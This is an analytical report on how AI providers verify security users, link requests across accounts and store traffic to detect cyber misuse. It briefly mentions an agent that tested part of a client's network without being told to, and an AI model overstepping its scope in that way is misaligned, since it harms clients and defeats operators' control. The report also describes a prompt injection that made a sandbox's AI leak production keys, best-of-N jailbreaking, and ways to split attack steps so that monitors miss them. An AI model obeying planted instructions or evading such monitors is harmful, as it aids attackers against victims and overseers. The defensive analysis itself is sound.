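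A company's administrator submits the application, which describes the company's security capabilities, its planned work and the OpenAI organization or workspace it will use. After approval, Daybreak takes effect only once an administrator turns it on for particular users or API projects. With some newer models, each API request must also name the tier, or the standard safeguards apply.

That setting is a declared use, and it is better evidence than the same declaration in a prompt because it has no effect outside an approved project. But a harness can include it in every request automatically, and then it shows only that the project has approval, not whether the current job is the kind of work OpenAI approved.

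### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026:

| Tier | Examples of work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 |
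| Specialized Access | Testing power grids or interbank transfer systems | Organizations | Up to 25 |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand is currently delaying Red Team Access decisions. It reviews Specialized Access with the US government.

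Red Team Access requires evidence of competence as well as identity. A testing firm can qualify with a recognized accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

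By default, approval covers only internal use, meaning work on the organization's own systems and independent bug-bounty research (looking for flaws under a company's published rules, often for a reward). Testing a client's systems needs separate approval. Usually, the firm's staff operate the model and review what the client receives, and the client never prompts the model. Anthropic does not yet approve products in which customers write the prompts, and OpenAI bars approved organizations from extending Daybreak access to their customers. If followed, these rules ensure that only verified people use the model.

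Neither company's programme documentation includes the rate of misuse among verified accounts, so outsiders cannot calculate how much verification should lower the odds of misuse.

### Telling end users apart

Most people who use a model through another company's product never apply to either programme. The provider has verified at most the business, which may have thousands of users. OpenAI partly addresses this with a safety identifier, a string the business attaches to each request to distinguish one end user from another.

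OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* advises businesses to make the identifier by hashing a username or email address. Hashing turns either one into a fixed code, so the same person gets the same code each time without OpenAI receiving the original. For visitors who haven't logged in, the business can send a session ID instead, though a returning visitor may then look like a new person.

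Suppose a company sells a coding assistant to 2,000 people through one OpenAI account, and one of them repeatedly asks for help breaking into a bank. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that if the activity passes OpenAI's thresholds and users have no identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole organization's access to its cyber models, including for the other 1,999 users. If each user has an identifier, OpenAI may suspend only the one responsible, after human review and warnings.

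Identifiers are optional, but a business that leaves them out puts its honest users at risk. OpenRouter, an intermediary, warns that requests without an identifier share one account-level identity with the model provider, so a block that one person triggers can affect the customer's whole account.

A safety identifier is a pseudonym, and its usefulness depends on the business that assigns it. A dishonest business could give an attacker a new identifier for every request. Even if the business is honest, a blocked user could open another account, though OpenAI asks businesses to prevent this. Under its general safety checks, OpenAI can block an identifier completely and currently has no way to unblock it, even if the block was a mistake.

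Identifiers could be especially useful in agent pipelines. An orchestrator may leave the reason for a job out of its instructions to subagents, but the harness can attach the administrator's code to every call. A scheduled job has no obvious end user, so its developer has to decide whether the code should represent the person who set up the job, the client who ordered it or the job itself. If every job at a security firm carries the same code, the identifier adds no information beyond what the account provides.

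### Identity, permission and consent

Evidence about an account holder is easy to mistake for evidence about a target. A passport establishes who someone is, and a certification suggests that the person does security work professionally, but neither shows whether Brightwell has agreed to a test of its order server.

| Evidence | Who holds the account? | May they do this kind of work? | Has this target consented? |
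|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie | Strong | Very little | None |
| Business registration | Strong | Little | None |
| Certifications and past test reports | Some | Fairly strong | None |
| Promise that someone approves every test | None | Some | Weak, since it names no target |
| Safety identifier | Pseudonym only | None | None |
| Signed permission to test a named system | Some | Some | Strong, if genuine |

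Neither programme's published application steps require the evidence in the last row. The contract that Anthropic accepts from small firms comes closest, but it concerns an earlier client, whose name may be blacked out.

Even evidence of professional work can mislead, because someone with a genuine record of helping companies can still attack them. Anthropic reports that one suspected ShinyHunters extortionist claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted.

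OpenAI says Trusted Access "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". The engagement scope is the agreed list of systems and methods for a test. If an agent can take sensitive actions, OpenAI tells the customer to compare each proposed tool call with that scope before running it. The harness should refuse unauthorized calls, hold ambiguous or high-risk ones for a person to review, and run nothing if the review system is down. OpenAI also recommends audit logs and separate limits on the agent's access to files and networks.

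Suppose the Brightwell administrator writes down a scope that allows tests of 10.20.4.17 on Saturday night and requires approval for anything that might interrupt orders. The harness would then handle these invented calls as follows:

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| scan_ports 10.20.4.17, Saturday 23:10 | Run | Address and time match |
| scan_ports 10.20.4.18, Saturday 23:12 | Refuse | This is the payroll server |
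| load_test 10.20.4.17, Saturday 23:15 | Ask the administrator | It might take the order system down |
| scan_ports 10.20.4.17, Monday 10:00 | Refuse | Wrong time |

Ordinary software can check an address and a time against the authorized scope without inferring anyone's intent. In the penetration test described earlier, this check would have stopped the agent that tested a third part of the client's network without being told to. It would not stop a dishonest customer, who could write any address into the scope or remove the check.

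A provider could make it harder to lie about authorization by asking customers to prove that they control the target. Anthropic already does something similar for access by having customers who reach Claude through a cloud company run a command to prove that they administer the cloud account. The same method could show that a customer controls a cloud server before an agent attacks it. It would be less useful for a private address such as 10.20.4.17, because thousands of companies may have a machine with that address. It would also require extra steps for hired testers, who have permission to test systems that they don't control.

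Anthropic's distinction between internal and external use gives it some evidence that a system's owner has consented to testing, without a separate document for each test. When an organization approved only for internal use tests its own systems, the tester is also the owner. If tool results name an unrelated hospital, the test would conflict with the terms of access unless the hospital runs a bug-bounty programme that allows it.

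### When someone else holds the key

Software usually identifies itself to a provider with an API key, a string of characters sent with every request. Anyone who copies the key can send requests as the account's owner. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell the key, use computing at someone else's expense, and hide their identity, since the requests are recorded under the owner's name. Three of the operations in its September 2026 report depended on stolen keys, all of which came from customers' systems rather than Anthropic's own.

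GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched public software containers for exposed keys and tested whether they worked. A local proxy then rotated the hacktivist's requests among the keys, so the requests were mixed with the owners' ordinary traffic. The hacktivist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organizations that Anthropic tracked as targets.

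The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014) found AI keys while breaking into companies. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. One operator also downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

GTG-50020 planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox processed. The instructions tricked the sandbox's AI system into disclosing the vendor's production keys for several model providers, and the operator's attacks then switched automatically to those keys. The operator also made more than a dozen failed attempts to access an unreleased Claude model.

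In any of these cases, a provider that recognized the account would have been reassured by the wrong person's record. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of legitimate security sessions and 1% of misuse sessions come from verified accounts. Verification then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05, which lowers the odds of misuse from 1:100 to 1:2,000. If thieves use verified customers' keys so often that 20% of misuse sessions come from those accounts, the ratio rises to 1 and the odds stay at 1:100. A provider still using the old ratio would underestimate the odds of misuse by a factor of 20.

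Thieves have a reason to prefer keys from verified accounts, because the model refuses fewer requests from those accounts. If 40% of misuse came from verified accounts, they would be twice as common in misuse as in legitimate use, and verification would count against a session. Anthropic doesn't report whether any of the stolen keys belonged to members of its verification programme, so this is a risk and not an established pattern.

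The owner's ordinary traffic also makes the theft harder to detect. If the owner sends 9,900 ordinary requests a day and the thief sends 100 harmful ones, only 1% of the account's requests are harmful, so a rule that flags accounts at 5% would miss this one. If the provider notices and suspends the account, the owner loses access while the thief moves on to another key. Stored traffic can sometimes reveal that two people are using one key, but when a request arrives, the key is the same whoever sent it.

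### Harder credentials to steal

OpenAI's physical key protects against phishing. Its response works only on the genuine website, so a criminal who lures someone to a fake sign-in page can't use that response. OpenAI introduced the stronger account security to protect defenders who have access to its more permissive models. Unattended software needs a different kind of protection, because no one is present to use a physical key when a harness starts.

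Anthropic requires organizations with Defense Access to replace API keys at least every seven days. This would have shortened the three weeks that GTG-50014 had with a single key, unless the thieves could also steal each replacement. Some thieves can steal replacements. Anthropic describes one whose websites offered discounted access to AI models and got visitors to install software that kept collecting new sessions after the victims had reset the old ones.

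From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will not allow any static or long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which software proves its identity through the platform it runs on and receives a temporary credential. OpenAI requires each project using GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted cyber model, to list the internet addresses that may send requests. This stops a thief who has copied only the key from using it on another network, but an intruder who controls the owner's server could still send requests from an approved address.

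Identity checks are vulnerable too. GTG-50020 built lookalike verification pages that relayed everything to a real service. Victims completed genuine checks while the operator captured their documents and the verified session. The provider of such a service would have an accurate record of the victim's identity but would be dealing with a criminal.

### Resellers

When someone buys access through a reseller, the person writing the prompts is the reseller's customer, not the account holder. Anthropic describes proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards or keys, then sell access in countries where Claude isn't available.

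In one ten-day period, the Chinese AI company Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic. The customers believed they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. One was an engineer building an internal system for a state-owned company. Another, who Anthropic thinks is probably linked to the Chinese military, wanted to know whether a person under video surveillance was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could not tell from the accounts which customer had written a request, and the customers had never agreed to Anthropic's rules.

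Some resellers also steal from their customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude, sent the traffic to a different model, and stole customers' Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers. An honest person looking for a discount could end up with an account that appears to belong to a criminal.

When Anthropic detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans the account if they don't. This avoids checking every user in advance. It works less well for stolen keys, because the real owner would pass the check.

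### People who can't or won't verify

Verification excludes some honest people. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier meant for penetration testing, so a freelance tester must apply as an organization or settle for the defensive tier. A one-person firm can't meet Anthropic's requirement for two certified testers, though it could qualify with a recent vulnerability credit in the firm's name. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym, perhaps because they study a government's spyware, may not want to give their passport to a provider or its contractor.

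OpenAI rejects applicants whose identity check shows that they are under 18, and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Its support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. Anyone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. OpenAI also removed Daybreak Blue access from some individuals while correcting its own error. It apologized, but asked them to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

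For others the process is quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on application security, gives a first-hand account of a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. The writer thought the block was correct and that approval probably depends on published work tied to a known organization. This is one person's guess, but if it is right, the process favors established researchers over newcomers.

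The providers reply that most people don't need special access. Anthropic's general models remain available for reviewing code, fixing known problems and sorting security alerts, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI has committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin rejects the idea of "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, although at the time the company was limiting its more permissive model to vetted applicants.

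These replies are reasonable for routine work but weaker for people whose legitimate work triggers refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August 2026 that many defenders still faced high refusal rates. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, has called for giving all defenders unrestricted models, and teiss, a security news site, reports that the dispute is helping Chinese open models gain users. A provider can't verify or monitor someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

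A lack of verification should count for little as evidence of misuse when few legitimate users are verified. If 5% of legitimate security users and 0.5% of misusers are verified, being unverified has a likelihood ratio of 1.05 for misuse. If the share of legitimate users who are verified rises to 80% and the share of misusers doesn't change, the ratio becomes about 5. As more legitimate users get verified, those who remain unverified look more suspicious, including those the provider turned away because of their age or where they live.

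## Linking activity across sessions and accounts

An intruder who fails an identity check can open another account, and an intruder with a dozen accounts can send each revealing request through a different one. The provider may then have plenty of evidence of the intruder's purpose, but spread across requests that look unrelated. It can link those requests only if they share something, such as an account, a target, an unusual template or a stored history that a program can search.

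### Six calls about one company

Suppose a provider receives these invented requests from four accounts. This time Brightwell Dental is the possible victim.

| Time | Account | Request | Ordinary reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | A | What can the public reach on Brightwell's order site? | Checking a supplier |
| Monday 14:30 | B | Turn these 40 names of Brightwell staff into email addresses | Preparing a sales mailing |
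| Tuesday 10:05 | C | Write a notice asking Brightwell staff to sign in again tonight | Announcing a new sign-in system |
| Tuesday 11:40 | C | Build a sign-in page in Brightwell's colors | Replacing the old page |
| Wednesday 02:15 | D | Check that this login works on Brightwell's order server | Testing a backup account |
| Wednesday 02:50 | D | Compress the customer folder there and copy it to this address | Nightly backup |

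A monitor that scored each request and then deleted it would have little reason to flag any of the six. Account records would link the two requests from C and the two from D, but only the company's name links all six. Together they look like a phishing attack in which someone studies the site, collects addresses, writes the lure, builds a fake sign-in page, tries a captured password and takes the customer records.

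If each request had a likelihood ratio of 2, any one of them would raise the odds of an attack from 1:10,000 to 1:5,000. The full set can be much stronger evidence. Suppose 30% of such attacks produce all six steps within a week, and the same six turn up by chance for one in 10,000 companies that nobody is attacking. The likelihood ratio for the set is then 3,000, and the odds become 3:10. An innocent explanation, such as a phishing exercise that Brightwell paid for, is still more likely, but a reviewer would have good reason to look.

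### When the link is wrong

The four accounts could easily belong to strangers. A might belong to a dental practice, B to an agency that sells to small firms, and C to a contractor redesigning Brightwell's sign-in page, while D might run the administrator's overnight backup. A monitor that treated the shared name as proof of a shared purpose would wrongly flag four customers' ordinary work as an intrusion.

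Chance matches are a much bigger problem for well-known targets. If 50,000 sessions a day mention a large bank, and each of the six steps appears in 1% of them, the provider has 500 sessions containing each step. A program could combine these into about 16 quadrillion complete but spurious attacks. Few people mention Brightwell, so unrelated sessions are much less likely to supply all six steps by chance.

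A million sessions form about 500 billion pairs, so even a test that wrongly links only one unrelated pair in a billion would create about 500 wrong links. A single wrong link can affect many people if the provider groups accounts by chains of links. Suppose an intruder's six accounts form one group and the accounts of 300 employees at an unrelated company form another. If one employee shares a VPN address with the intruder and the provider treats that as a link, all 300 employees end up in the intruder's group.

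A provider can limit the harm from wrong links by requiring two unrelated kinds of link, or by using links only to choose what a person reviews. It should also give evidence from one account less weight when applying it to a linked account. If a link has a 60% chance of being right, even certain proof against one account leaves roughly a 40% chance that the other account's owner was not involved. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced systems for linking requests, but neither announcement included an error rate.

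### How much to store, and for how long

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), notes that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it remembers something. That memory doesn't have to include the full text of earlier requests. Even under its ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. For the Brightwell requests, those results might be six low scores, which nobody could reinterpret once the text was gone.

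A provider could store a little more, such as the name of each target and a label for each step. That would be enough to link the six requests, but it would preserve only what the provider had thought to record. If investigators learned of a new attack method a week later, they couldn't search old traffic for it. This is probably the best argument for keeping full text.

The right storage period depends on the kind of misuse. Best-of-N jailbreaking means sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is about 95%. The variations resemble each other and can arrive within minutes, so storing prompts for an hour might be enough to notice them.

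The Brightwell requests were spread over almost two days, and no 24-hour window would contain more than four of them. If the attacker waited eight days between requests, a 30-day window wouldn't contain more than four either, though the attacker would risk Brightwell changing the captured password in the meantime. A 30-day window would have covered the three weeks for which suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key, but the choice of 30 days still looks like a judgment call. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic never argued for that specific number.

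### The 2026 dispute over storage

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs of its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, become visible only across multiple requests. The rule affected organizations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, which could keep using older models under their existing terms. It changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule now also applies to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models.

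Customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, also objected to their data leaving Amazon. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that data from every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed inside Amazon's systems, but that customers using the new models had to send theirs to Anthropic, where staff might review it. Securosis, a security research firm, wrote that Amazon had gone from a neutral broker to "a passthrough". The arrangement has since changed, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* now states that Amazon stores and processes the retained text itself and doesn't share it with the companies that make the models.

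In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quoted this prediction on August 19, the day OpenAI announced a different approach. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed that approach, Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across related interactions without letting the company's staff read them. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

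On September 1, Anthropic responded to its customers' complaints with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which announced a system Anthropic had designed with more than 100 organizations, including large banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ZDR. Anthropic limits this interim arrangement to customers' own internal business applications and may withdraw it, for example after misuse.

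### How the two designs work

| Step | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses this | On infrastructure the customer controls; OpenAI is also developing storage on its own servers |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The customer, if the customer chooses this | The customer, for text on OpenAI's servers |
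| What the automated system reads | A rolling window of traffic | Related interactions |
| What a flag produces | A "Safety Case" for the customer, without prompts or responses | A full alert for the customer; only the category and severity for OpenAI |
| Who reviews it | The customer's staff | The customer's staff; OpenAI decides about enforcement |
| Who can appeal | The announcement describes no appeal | The customer, by sharing relevant text with OpenAI |

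The designs now keep the text in very similar places. In August, Gogia could still distinguish the companies by saying that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer holds the case too and receives flags directly. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether it also receives a copy.

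The provider's software can still read text encrypted with a customer's key, because the monitor must decrypt text to analyze it. However, Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains that customers can audit the use of their key and remove Anthropic's access. A customer who removed access during an attack could presumably hide the stored history from the monitor, so a provider would need to stop serving the model at the same moment.

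Customers also need a way to check that only the monitor reads their text. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali proposes confidential computing and remote attestation. In confidential computing, hardware shields a running program from the people who operate the machine. In remote attestation, the hardware proves which program is running. Tetali lists appeals and software updates among the remaining difficulties. An update replaces the program that the customer has checked. OpenAI's preview doesn't specify whether Private Safety Processing uses either technique.

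### Rollout by December 2026

Anthropic's system is further along. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in late November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the system as a public beta for eligible organizations. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform and the Amazon and Google clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. AWS plans to end Bedrock's interim zero data retention arrangement on December 31, 2026, and then keep traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks.

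In August, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers. *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, in The Next Web, cites a Bloomberg report that these included Microsoft and Databricks. OpenAI planned to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but by early December neither the paper nor news of a wider rollout seems to have appeared. The Next Web observed that outsiders would need the paper to check the claim that the system finds patterns while nobody at OpenAI reads the text, so apparently they still can't check it.

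### The privacy objection

The companies that objected to Anthropic's rule generally accepted the security argument for it, but many work under strict rules about who may see legal advice, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. If Anthropic had also held such data, they would have had to notify their customers and rewrite contracts. The Next Web adds that storage by a provider is hard to approve under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

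The objection is stronger for agents, because their requests contain far more text than chat messages and often include whole files. Thirty days of traffic from an agent at a law firm could include most of the documents in a case, and nearly all of the stored text would concern people who had done nothing wrong.

Anthropic replies that it can store text without people reading it. By default, its staff can't open retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. The company deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic also says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

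These protections are substantial, but they don't help a bank whose regulator objects to an outside company holding the data at all. Storage under the customer's control helps in that case, but it is less useful to a customer who promised that no copy would exist anywhere. "Zero data retention" used to mean that the text disappeared after processing, but under the new systems it means that the customer keeps a copy and the provider doesn't.

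The customer also has to pay for the storage and have staff examine the alerts. If a bank ran a million agent sessions a month and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, its staff would have to clear 1,000 false alarms a month. Gogia thinks ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

### Activity spread over several customers or providers

Both companies justify their systems partly by attacks that use many accounts. But if accounts A to D in the Brightwell example belong to four different customers, their text may be stored separately under four different keys. Neither company said in its announcement whether its monitor can compare one customer's traffic with another's. A single customer may be a large organization with thousands of accounts, so a monitor could link activity "across accounts" without comparing two customers.

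Using Claude through more than one cloud can divide the evidence further. Pogorelec reports that Amazon operates the safeguards for Claude on Bedrock, Google operates them for its managed version, and the data stays within each company's environment. An attacker who used both could split the six requests between two monitors, even though the same model answered all of them. Google Cloud logs prompts and responses for up to 30 days on outside models it designates "Advanced AI", but only for its own share of the traffic.

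Splitting the work among different companies' models has the same effect, and some attackers already do this. Providers could exchange short records of suspicious targets instead of full conversations. Hashing the targets' names would give little privacy, because anyone can hash a list of known web domains and look for matches. Sharing would also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly linked a customer to an attack, that customer might lose access to several providers.

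No provider can monitor an open-weight model running on a user's own computer, so these models leave an even larger gap. The Brightwell attacker could use one to write the false notice and the sign-in page, which are fairly easy to write. The provider would then receive only a question about a public website, a formatting job, a login check and a backup. Those four requests are much weaker evidence of phishing than the full set, however long the provider stores them.

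Brightwell could see some activity that the providers miss. Its server would record the login at 02:15 and the copying that followed, whichever model the attacker used. If Brightwell reported the attack, a provider could search its stored traffic for the company's name and work backwards from any matches. Under the new systems, much of that traffic would be stored in customers' own accounts, so the search might need the monitor's help or each customer's consent.

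### Customers who review their own flags

Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is a victim. A bank's security team will want to know if someone has stolen a key, an employee is misusing the model, or an agent has broken into an internal database. The team also has evidence the provider lacks, such as employment records and contracts for security tests.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works badly when the organization itself is responsible for an attack. If a security firm attacked companies that never hired it, the firm would receive the Safety Case about its own attack, and could close it or learn from it which behavior to avoid. Anthropic's eligibility screening and checks on individual requests would still provide some protection, but the new monitoring exists because checks on single requests miss this kind of attack.

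OpenAI is in a somewhat better position, since it receives the category and severity of each alert and can act on them. But it still can't see the text, and "offensive cyber activity, high severity" could describe either the dishonest firm or an honest one with a signed contract. The honest firm might have to show OpenAI confidential material about its client to show that its work is legitimate. The dishonest firm could share only the parts that support its story.

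A customer who controls the storage might also delete or edit records before the monitor reads them. The provider could keep a numbered fingerprint of each record, which would reveal deletions and edits without preserving the text. Neither announcement mentions such a check.
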